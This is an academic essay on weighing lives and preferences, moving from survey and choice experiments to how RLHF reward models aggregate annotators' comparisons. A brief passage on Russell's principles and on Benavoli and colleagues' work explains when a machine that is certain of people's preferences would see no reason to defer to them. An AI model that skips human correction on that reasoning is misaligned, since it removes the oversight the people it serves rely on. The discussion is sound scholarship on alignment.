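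*The theory can require that everyone's rational preferences match the facts about which lives are better.* Everyone then agrees, but only because the theory counts anyone who disagrees as irrational. What Robert would rationally want could depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he does not care about her. The explanation is also circular, since a life is better because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer better lives.

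A defender of extended preferences could accept that some lives can't be compared, since the choice between Olga's life and Neil's may well have no answer. But under the second option, almost every comparison between people fails, including the ones governments rely on most.

### Whether preferences can settle the scale

The case of the four patients suggests that we cannot choose a normalisation from preferences alone. The equal range and the equal spread start from the same preferences, so we cannot use Ana's ranking or the patients' to show that one method is correct. Asking them which method they prefer would not help, because Ana would want the equal range and the patients would want the equal spread, and the authority would have to weigh their preferences against each other to settle the dispute.

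It could hold a vote, but that would give a mild preference the same influence as a desperate one. It could also defend the equal range by arguing that everybody should count for one. That is a respectable moral reason, but it comes from an idea of fairness, not from what Ana and the patients want. A preference utilitarian can adopt it openly but must then give up the claim that only preferences determine the result.

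Greaves and Lederman suggest one way to resist this conclusion. Preferences may have a strength that can be compared between people, as a basic fact that no ranking captures. We do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If such facts exist, there is a correct scale, and an equal range or an equal spread is at best an estimate of it. Preferences would then settle the comparison, but choices among lotteries would not reveal the answer. Greaves and Lederman admit that this idea needs much more work.

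Without a correct scale, the authority can still use a range of weights. Suppose it accepts any scale on which a cure counts for 0.2 to 1 times as much as saving Ana, which covers all the ranges and spreads calculated above. Six cures then outweigh saving her on every accepted scale. Three cures count for 0.6 to 3 times as much as saving her, so the authority cannot choose between them and Ana without choosing a scale. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) similarly models comparisons between people as a partial ranking.

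## Whether people's choices about lives fit one scale

An authority that has agreed on a range of weights still has to find out what people prefer, usually from surveys, experiments or records of what they buy. If each person's preferences fit one scale, people should pay more to prevent a larger harm, give consistent answers when the question changes form, and be able to rank any two outcomes. Researchers have tested all three predictions, and people's responses often don't match them.

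Some failures to fit one scale are mistakes, which people would correct if someone pointed them out. Others are refusals that people would stand by after thinking it over. Mistakes make preferences hard to measure but do not show that lives and cures lack a common scale. A considered refusal is some evidence that no common scale exists, though people can also hold firm for bad reasons.

### Paying to prevent more deaths

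In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to use surveys to put a price on the damage, and it hired researchers to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They asked how much each person would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl would otherwise die. Separate groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

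| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The averages leave out 29% of the answers, mostly from people who gave no figure or answered $0 in protest. In a second survey, about oil spills, people offered no more to reduce the damage from all spills than to reduce the damage from small ones alone.

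Exxon stood to gain from these results, although one of the researchers later wrote that the company had not influenced the work. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* replies that the bird survey should not decide the matter alone, because there are over 30 other tests with separate groups. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes. Their main analysis gave an ambiguous answer.

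Similar things happen with human lives. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. The first answer implies paying about $1,100 per life and the second $100. People seem to have judged the institute partly by the proportion of patients it would save.

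Few of these respondents would deny that saving 100,000 people is better than saving 9,000. Each person in the bird survey saw only one number, so none of them contradicted themselves, and many may have named a sum that felt right for a good cause. The results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn such answers into a price per life, but they are no reason to think that the additional deaths matter less.

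### Choosing and pricing

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more direct contradiction in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 students in the first experiment, 73% priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. No single scale can rank the safer bet both above and below the riskier one. The usual explanation is that people set a price by starting from the largest prize and adjusting too little for the odds, which looks like a mistake.

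*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a related difference between choosing and "matching", in which people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally good. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic reported it in 1988, using road deaths as one example. One safety programme would reduce yearly deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of respondents chose the first, so they were willing to pay an extra $43 million to save 70 more people, or about $614,000 per person saved. Other respondents were not told the first programme's cost and had to say what cost would make the two equally attractive. Almost all gave a figure below $55 million, which implies that they would prefer the second programme if the first cost $55 million.

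Psychologists call this the prominence effect. People tend to favour the option that is better on what matters most, here the number of lives, when they have to choose, but pay more attention to the exchange rate when they have to match two options. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, examine both this effect and distorted judgements of how bad each condition is as reasons why people want to change rankings like Oregon's.

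The oil-spill survey by Desvousges and colleagues found a similar gap. Only 3% of people asked to name the most they would pay said $1,000 or more, but 34% of those asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes.

A hedonist can treat these results as a fault in the survey, because for a hedonist the value of preventing a death does not depend on what anyone says about it. The results are a bigger problem for preference utilitarians. If people settle on a rate of exchange between lives and money only when asked, and the form of the question decides which rate they give, there may be no earlier preference for the authority to satisfy. Harsanyi could answer that only well-informed and carefully considered preferences count. That reply works if people who saw both their answers would settle on the same rate whichever question came first, but these experiments did not test that.

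### Rating health and rationing care

In the standard gamble and the time trade-off, people make choices about their own health. An authority that uses the results to decide whom to treat assumes that the same numbers show how people would ration care among others.

Peter Ubel and colleagues tested this assumption on economics students in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996). The students first valued three states of health by a standard gamble, a time trade-off or a rating scale. The researchers then used each student's answers to write rationing choices with options that the student should have found equally good. Some of these choices involved patients with fatal appendicitis. For example, a student who valued life with Ben's pain at 0.8 should find saving one such patient as good as curing five people like Ben.

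The students rejected these exchanges. In their choices, they valued treating severely ill people between ten and 100,000 times as highly as their earlier answers implied. If they judged Ana's case the same way, it would take between 50 and 500,000 cures, rather than five, to equal the value of her life.

Much of this gap may not be a mistake. The standard gamble measures what risks a student would take with their own life, while a rationing choice also involves judging who has the strongest claim to help. A student who thinks the worst-off patients should come first can sincerely give both answers. This part of the result is evidence that people reject an unweighted sum of utilities, though it can't show that they are right to do so.

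However, the rationing choices also conflicted with one another. Students treated one treatment as ten times as beneficial as another in some scenarios and 100 times as beneficial in others. Fixed priority for sicker patients cannot explain this, because if one severe case counts for ten moderate ones, and one moderate case for ten mild ones, then a severe case must count for 100 mild ones however we ask. Voorhoeve's rule of counting only relevant claims could explain some conflicts, because a mild condition may be relevant to a moderate one but not to a fatal one. Confusion about large ratios could also produce conflicts. The researchers concluded that health ratings do not translate easily into social policy, but that rationing questions should not replace them until the answers become more consistent.

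### A life against money, or against another life

Some people object to comparing lives with money at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange "taboo" if it sets something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money, and "tragic" if both sides are sacred.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend it on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, there was only one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needed it too. The researchers also varied Robert's decision and how long he took to reach it. They combined participants' ratings into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7.

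| Average outrage when Robert… | Johnny or $1 million | Johnny or the other boy |
|---|---|---|
| saves Johnny | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| chooses the alternative | 5.41 | 3.81 |
| decides quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| decides after long thought | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of Robert if he deliberated for a long time when choosing between two children, but worse of him if he did so when considering the money. Even when he saved Johnny in the taboo version, average outrage was 3.43 if he had hesitated and 1.51 if he had not. Participants who read the taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation, which the researchers interpret as the participants' way of reaffirming their own values.

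An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that the taboo depends on people's politics. In it, 127 students from campus political groups judged various sales. Selling body organs, votes or adoption rights provoked much more outrage than paying for food or house cleaning (4.48 against 2.68), but the libertarians hardly objected. Only 12 students qualified as libertarians, so the comparison is rough.

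Tetlock and colleagues connect their results to Raz's view that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something properly. The results also fit Chang's alternative, that people think a child's life is emphatically better than a larger salary budget. Someone who believes this will be just as disturbed by a manager who has to think about the choice. The outrage therefore doesn't show that people find the two incomparable, and most participants seem to have had no difficulty ranking them.

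The $1 million would have paid for equipment and doctors, which could save other patients. Described that way, Robert's taboo choice looks much more like a tragic one. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo exchange once someone presents it as tragic or routine. If so, many people who refuse are objecting to how the exchange is described, rather than expressing a settled judgement that a life can't be weighed against what the money would buy. A pluralist could answer that the new description persuades people to overlook a real difference. But the health authority's budget does pay for other people's treatment, so describing its choice as one between patients is accurate.

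### Letting people decline to choose

To test the completeness axiom, researchers have to distinguish someone who cannot rank two options from someone who is indifferent between them. In an ordinary experiment, either person may pick either option. The experiments that try to tell these two cases apply small gambles for money rather than choices about lives.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone choices involving lotteries at a small cost. Someone who finds the options equally good has no reason to pay to postpone. The researchers concluded from the delays that preferences are significantly incomplete. The inference assumes that people delay because they cannot yet rank the options, rather than because they like to keep them open.

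In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered students in Maastricht a random choice instead. The students faced two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing their chosen colour.

1. The mix in the first urn was known and changed by five balls at a time, so the chance of winning ran from 100% down to 0% over 21 decisions. The mix in the second urn was unknown and stayed the same.
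2. In each decision, students could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them.
3. A student with complete preferences, under the standard theories, should be indifferent at one step at most, because each step makes the first urn worse. Using the device several times therefore suggests an inability to rank the urns.

The researchers analysed the 35 of 55 students who had avoided plainly inferior choices in the first and last decisions. Of these, 48% used the device at least twice. To check for carelessness, the researchers offered another group a guaranteed €7.50 instead of the unknown urn, and 90% of them used the device at most once. When a third group was offered a €20 prize on the unknown urn, the undecided range moved towards better odds on the first urn, as it should if students had a range of estimates for the unknown mix.

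Some students might enjoy leaving things to chance, or see it as a way to hedge. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to separate these motives from incomplete preferences. Again, about half of the participants made choices that did not fit the standard theories. Of these, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations. The evidence for incompleteness is therefore clear for only about a quarter of all participants.

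Later work also separates these explanations. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) find choices that even flexible models of complete preferences often cannot explain, and trace deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) finds that less than 15% of observations fit a real preference for mixtures of two lotteries.

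The largest of these studies, Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), let people say that they didn't know. The researchers recruited 639 Americans online and showed them 50 pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each pair, participants could prefer either gamble, rank the two equally or say that they did not know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each person's rankings to predict which of two further gambles that person would prefer, and based some of the bonuses on the prediction. They left "I don't know" answers out of the prediction.

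About 39% of participants gave that answer at least once, but they gave it in only about 3% of all comparisons. They gave it mostly when comparing very different gambles, and took longer over it than over any other answer. Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little, since the same proportion of people gave the answer in a version with known odds. The gaps seem to have come mainly from people's unsettled attitudes to risk. Better information about Ben's operation might therefore not close the gap in his preferences.

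When the same people ranked the gambles without being able to say they were indifferent or didn't know, they violated transitivity far more often. Indifference and incomplete preferences explained about a third of these violations. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues similarly find that people choose more consistently among real goods when they can defer the choice. In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, 95% of participants also reversed at least one clear preference between the two versions of the task. The researchers count these reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, but participants made so many comparisons that ordinary mistakes could explain many of them.

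For simple gambles, the completeness axiom is false for many people but nearly right for most comparisons, and Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well here. When they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the proportion of people who could not rank at least one pair rose to 76%. Choosing between Ana and 100 cures is harder than any of these gambles and much less familiar, so people probably can't always rank such options. But 75% of those who answered "I don't know" explained that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and only 17% that they didn't know how to compare the two, so the answer is not a principled refusal to compare.

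### The Moral Machine

The best-known study of choices between lives, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), gave people no way to decline a comparison. Visitors to a website decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and some included pets. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would spare a group.

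The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped countries with similar answers into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Taiwan, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. People in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. The visitors were not representative of their countries, and those who gave personal details were mostly young men. The scenarios also compared only deaths, so an authority cannot use the study to work out how many cures equal a life.

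Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the forced choice. When they added an option to treat both sides equally, most people chose it for features such as sex, age and social status. This looks more like a principled refusal than a mistake, because people can see that one pedestrian is older and still think the car should ignore age. It does not show that the lives are incommensurable, since people who want equal treatment may believe that the two lives have the same value.

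Averaging forced choices hides the view that age should not matter. Suppose 70 of 100 people hold this view and pick at random when they have to choose, while the other 30 always spare the younger person. The younger person then survives in about 65% of the decisions. Judging by this average, the public would seem to moderately prefer saving the young, although 70 people have no such preference and the other 30 have an absolute one.

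## Turning many people's preferences into one reward for a machine

The Moral Machine's researchers averaged forced choices to describe what people think. Companies that build AI systems combine forced choices too, but they use the result to change how a machine behaves. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to continue text. Its developers then want its answers to be helpful and harmless, qualities that are hard to define in advance but fairly easy to recognise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback:

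1. People known as annotators read a user's request and two possible answers, and pick the better one.
2. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single number, its reward.
3. They adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Developers usually treat disagreement between annotators as error in measuring a shared judgement, which is reasonable if the question is whether a summary contains a mistake. But if annotators disagree because they value different things, the reward model is combining their preferences, as the health authority's sum does, and we can ask what rule it uses to combine them.

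### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every reward does not change the probability.

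Training adjusts the rewards to fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible by minimizing a total penalty, called the loss. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))). This penalty is close to zero when the chosen answer has a much higher reward than the rejected one, and large when it has a much lower reward.

### Reward models as voting rules

In the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any number, the fitted rewards rank answers in the same order as a voting method called the Borda rule. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. Applied to answers, this ranks them by how often annotators would prefer them to a randomly drawn rival.

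At the best fit, no small change in one answer's reward can reduce the loss. This is true only if the formula's predicted win rate for that answer, averaged over its rivals, equals the actual rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher reward.

Suppose a company is training an assistant to advise health authorities, and annotators compare three recommendations:

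- a: save Ana
- b: cure ten patients like Ben
- c: cure nine of those patients and leave the rest of the money unspent

Fifty-five percent of the annotators think dying patients should come first and rank the recommendations a, b, c, so a majority prefers a to both b and c. The other 45% rank them b, c, a. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows, with the reward of a set to 0.

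| Recommendation | Borda points from 100 annotators | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted reward | Share won without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: save Ana | 110 | 55% | 0 | 55% |
| b: cure ten patients | 145 | 72.5% | 0.53 | 45% |
| c: cure nine patients | 45 | 22.5% | −0.99 | – |

The assistant would learn to recommend the ten cures. The fitted rewards imply that 63% of annotators prefer b to a, when only 45% do, because the fit matches each recommendation's average across comparisons rather than the result of each comparison.

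If the developers had left out c, a would have had a higher reward than b. Everyone thinks c is worse than b, so nobody would choose it, yet including it reverses the order of a and b. This breaks the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. It is also a practical problem, because c is nearly a copy of b, and language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide what makes two answers close.

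Some developers replace the annotators' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the rewards. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. It would rank answer *a* first, but it treats a 55% majority the same as a unanimous one.

There is a case for the Borda result, since nobody puts b last, while 45% of annotators put a last. Halpern and colleagues say that the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and critics complain that it therefore favours bland ones. Whether b is better by the utilitarian sum depends on how strong the preferences are. Suppose their strength is measured on a common scale from 0 to 1. If the 55% rate a at 1 and b at 0.9, while the others rate b at 1 and a at 0, the averages are 0.55 for a and about 0.95 for b. If the 55% instead rate b at only 0.1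 and the others rate a at 0.9, every annotator's ranking stays the same, but the averages become about 0.96 for a and 0.51 for b.

### How comparisons hide the strength of preferences

Real annotators do not always pick the answer they prefer, and their inconsistency is some evidence of how strong their preferences are. If Ben picked one answer over another 99% of the time, his preference would probably be stronger than if he picked it 60% of the time. With enough repeated questions, we could work out the differences between the utilities he assigns to the answers. But developers often have only a few choices from each annotator, and they pool the choices of different annotators.

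In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study what can be lost by pooling people's preferences. They assume each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1. When a person chooses between two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice from the difference in that person's utilities, multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer.

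Suppose β is 10. Thirty annotators prefer saving Ana to the cures by 1, the full length of the scale, and 70 prefer the cures by 0.1. Adding up the strengths of these preferences favours Ana by 30 to 7. But the 30 pick Ana almost every time and the 70 pick the cures 73% of the time, so Ana wins only 49% of the comparisons and the cures get the higher reward. This happens because a preference ten times as strong moves a person's answers only about twice as far from an even split.

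We would see the same 49% if all 100 annotators preferred the cures by about 0.005, and the sum would then favour the cures. If each person answers only once, we cannot tell these two groups apart by any analysis of the pooled answers.

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest achievable average utility by the average utility a given method achieves, and take the worst case.

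| Method | Worst-case ratio for large β | Ratio when β is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about 5 |
| Standard reward, with no penalty for changing the language model | Between about β and β²/4 | More than 5, at most about 25 |
| Standard reward, with the language model kept close to the original | Grows exponentially, or has no limit | – |
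| Nash learning, which uses no reward | About β/2 | About 5 |

The first bound comes from a group in which a small minority gives one answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the majority gives that answer 0 and all the others a tiny positive utility. The minority's favorite has by far the highest average utility. But with the right group sizes, every comparison splits evenly, so no method can find that answer from the data. If people answer more questions, the bound still holds for any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every rival.

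Keeping the language model close to the original can cause much larger losses. Suppose a large majority rates answer z at 1, x at 1/β and y at 0, while a tiny minority wants only y. Nearly all comparisons involve z, and y loses to z slightly less often than x does, so y gets a higher reward than x. If the original model almost never produces z, training can do little except shift it from x to y, which hardly anyone wants. For some ways of choosing which pairs annotators compare, the possible loss has no upper limit.

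These are worst cases, so they do not show how much welfare real systems lose. The ratio also grows as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the answer they prefer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it. The bounds also assume that everyone's utilities lie on a common scale, so they leave out any loss from comparing people wrongly.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

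In the ideal case, the reward respects unanimous preferences. In the example, everyone prefers b to c, and b gets the higher reward. Real reward models cannot set each answer's reward separately, because they also have to score answers that nobody has compared. Instead, they calculate the reward from features of the answer. The simplest kind, a linear model, uses a weighted sum of those features. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and others that a linear model with the smallest possible loss can give the lower reward to an answer that every annotator prefers.

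Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single annotator. To add numbers to their example, suppose the annotator judges answers by accuracy plus half of their detail. The first answer is as accurate as the second and more detailed by 1. The third is more accurate than the second by 0.01 and less detailed by 0.01. The annotator ranks the first answer top, then the third, then the second.

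Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1. Putting twice as much weight on accuracy as on detail would get every comparison right. But the answers differ greatly in detail in the two comparisons that involve the first answer, and the loss falls further if the model assigns a higher probability to the annotator's choices in those two. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on detail and ranks the second answer above the third, although the only annotator prefers the third.

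With several annotators, nobody has to impose a limit on the model's weights, because disagreements between annotators have much the same effect. Large weights make the model very confident, so when annotators disagree, it would be confidently wrong about some of them. The disagreements can also reverse a preference that all the annotators share.

This result matters for preference utilitarianism because a positively weighted sum of the annotators' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, would always give a higher reward to an answer that everyone preferred. A reward model that reverses a unanimous preference is therefore not calculating such a sum, whatever the weights.

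Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible models. The reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, given suitable limits on the network's parameters. Their example needs only three annotators. Two agree about everything, and the third disagrees with them about every pair of answers but one. The answers in that pair are almost identical, so the disputed comparisons determine how the reward slopes between them, and the answer that all three annotators like less gets the higher reward. The example uses eight answers for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A larger model could fit any one of these examples but would fail on another.

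Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more serious when developers use a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat each one as a voter. A less helpful and more toxic answer could then get the higher reward. They also found that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the compared answers always differ by the same amount and the differences point equally often in every direction. Even then, it can violate majority preferences. Developers can choose comparisons that come closer to meeting these conditions, but language models are unlikely to produce answers spread so evenly.

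Another approach requires agreement with the annotators directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a rule by Ge and others that fills the ranking step by step, using Copeland scores, and never puts an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that this works only if a linear reward can represent the preferences. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings. They therefore add a separate correction to each answer's reward, keeping the total correction as small as possible. Developers cannot use such corrections for answers that annotators have not seen, so a second version also reduces the errors of the linear part alone. On real data from several annotators, this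 version violated unanimous and majority preferences 16.12% less often than the standard linear model.

### Russell's proposal

Better data and better rules might make a reward represent people's preferences more accurately. Whether machines should serve those preferences at all is a philosophical question. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that they should. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, state his three principles:

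- The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
- It is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The first principle is close to preference utilitarianism. The second gives the machine a reason to let people correct it. Suppose an assistant can book an operation for Ben and estimates a 60% chance that he would gain 10 from it and a 40% chance that he would lose 10. Booking it has an expected value of 2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If the assistant asks first and Ben knows what he wants, he will accept only if he would gain, so asking has an expected value of 6.

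Asking is worth less if Ben sometimes answers wrongly. If he answered wrongly 40% of the time, asking would be worth 2, no more than booking the operation straight away. A machine that was certain of his preferences but thought he might answer wrongly would calculate a higher value for not asking.

Benavoli and colleagues connect this to incomplete preferences. As before, Ben has two utility functions, which rate life in pain at 0.7 and 0.9, so he cannot rank an operation with an 80% chance of success against his present life. If he has to choose, he may give more weight to one function today and to the other next month, and so give different answers. His underlying preferences are consistent, but a machine built to use a single utility function can only treat the change as a mistake.

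Benavoli and colleagues prove a general result about a rational person with two utility functions. They assume that the weights on the two functions vary slightly each time the person has to choose. The person's choices then look almost exactly like those of someone with a single, averaged utility function who makes random errors, most often where the two functions conflict. If the machine also treats its estimate of the averaged function as certain, it never has a reason to defer to the person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a procedure which forces people to choose is "flawed from the start".

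Like Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, the proof gives a good reason to let annotators say they cannot rank two answers. However, the conclusion that the machine never defers holds only if the machine is certain about the person's utilities. A machine that kept track of its uncertainty, as Russell proposes, might still ask Ben if it had learned from forced choices. A reward model that gives only a number, with no measure of uncertainty, does not follow Russell's second principle, so its failures do not refute his proposal.

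### Objections to preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader criticism. It rejects or qualifies all four claims of what it calls the "preferentist" approach: people's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences; rational agents maximise expected utility; a machine that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and a machine that serves many should satisfy their combined preferences.

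Against the first part, they argue that people's mistakes are systematic. The usual models of choice assume random errors, which cancel out over many answers. But if people regularly overestimate small risks, a machine using these models will infer that they care more about those risks than they do. Teaching it to recognise biases is difficult because behaviour alone does not separate biases from preferences. In principle, someone who tries to satisfy their preferences could make the same choices as someone with the opposite preferences who always tries to frustrate them. The machine therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot learn by watching them.

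Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people form their preferences from reasons and values, sometimes only when asked, and that these values may have no common measure. In their view, rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and the theory gives no guidance about which preferences are acceptable. Preferences also change over time and between contexts. If Ben wants one thing today and another next year, it is unclear which preference an assistant should satisfy.

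Another objection is that annotators' choices may not show what they prefer. If a company asks which of two answers is less harmful, an annotator may choose one by that standard without preferring it overall. Adding up such choices and treating the total as what people want confuses judgements about harm with preferences.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a preference ranking omits the reasons behind it. Someone may put career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. Correcting preferences for the effects of addiction or missing information requires a standard from outside the ranking, a difficulty Harsanyi's filters also face.

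Russell could accept much of this and reply that it shows how hard preferences are to learn, so a machine should remain uncertain about them. This is a good answer to the objections about bias and missing information, but a weaker one to the claim that a fully informed person may have no settled preference to learn, or one that others have no duty to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that machines should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

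### What the alternatives still have to decide

Asking each annotator for more than a single comparison would recover some of the missing information about preference strength. In the example with 30 strong and 70 weak preferences, suppose we asked each annotator the same question twice and they answered independently each time. Their two answers would match 72% of the time on average. If everybody preferred the cures by 0.005, the answers would match only about half the time, so we could distinguish that group from the first. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of preferences under certain conditions, and that asking for the best of three answers can do much the same. The time people take to answer may also help.

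Developers would still have to decide how to combine people's utilities into one reward. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The two answers tie if developers add the utilities, but the first scores higher if they multiply them. Asking people how strongly they prefer each answer can't settle which calculation is right.

Nash learning from human feedback does not use a reward. It treats training as a game in which two players each try to give the answer that annotators would prefer, and it looks for a strategy that no other strategy beats on average. In the worked case, that strategy always recommends saving Ana, whether or not c is available. If three equal groups of annotators ranked three answers a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then two thirds would prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. No answer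 would beat both of the others, so the strategy would give each answer a third of the time.

The method has the best possible guarantee against lost welfare when each person answers once. But it favours the cures in the case of the 30 and the 70, because 51% of the answers favour them. When there is no overall winner, two health authorities in the same position may get different advice. Someone who would toss a coin between patients with equal claims might accept that, but an authority that must justify its decisions might not.

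Developers can also keep several rewards, either for different groups of people or for different values. With group rewards, an assistant can offer several answers, let users choose a point of view, or vary its answers in proportion to the groups' sizes. These options suit a request for a poem better than the choice between Ana and the cures, because the authority's budget allows only one decision for everyone. Developers must also decide how to divide people into groups. Fitting the reward to each individual avoids that decision but may reinforce what people already believe.

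Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that different values should have separate rewards. If one number combines helpfulness and safety, a very high helpfulness score can hide a serious safety violation. They also propose treating some requirements as strict limits and passing unresolved conflicts to people who are accountable for the decision. They would keep ordinary preference learning for ordinary requests. In a small test with 91 invented prompts and four language models, only 13.7% of responses handled a conflict of values, a disagreement or missing information in the way the paper recommends.

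Strict limits raise the problem of lexical priority again. Benavoli and colleagues want a machine to give absolute priority to shutdown instructions, which are clear enough for this to work. They concede that a strict rule against killing might stop a machine from driving a car at all.

Explicit norms are another option. Some companies already train models on written principles, which can include reasons and fit a particular role. But Edelman and colleagues warn that vague text may fail in new situations, as when a moderation system bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent what people care about in a more structured way and separate lasting values from passing wants, though they say this work is still mostly theoretical. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone must combine different people's views to write the principles,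 and then decide what to do when two principles conflict. A norm that both Ana and Ben could accept would be better than a sum that ignores one of them, but if they cannot agree on one, the authority still needs a way to choose.

### The defence of a single reward

A defender of the single reward can answer that an agent must eventually act. Benavoli and colleagues describe a machine that learns several utilities and takes no action when the options are incomparable. If the health authority does nothing, Ana dies and nobody gets a cure, which is worse than either programme. The machine could refer the choice to an official, but the official would then have to make it.

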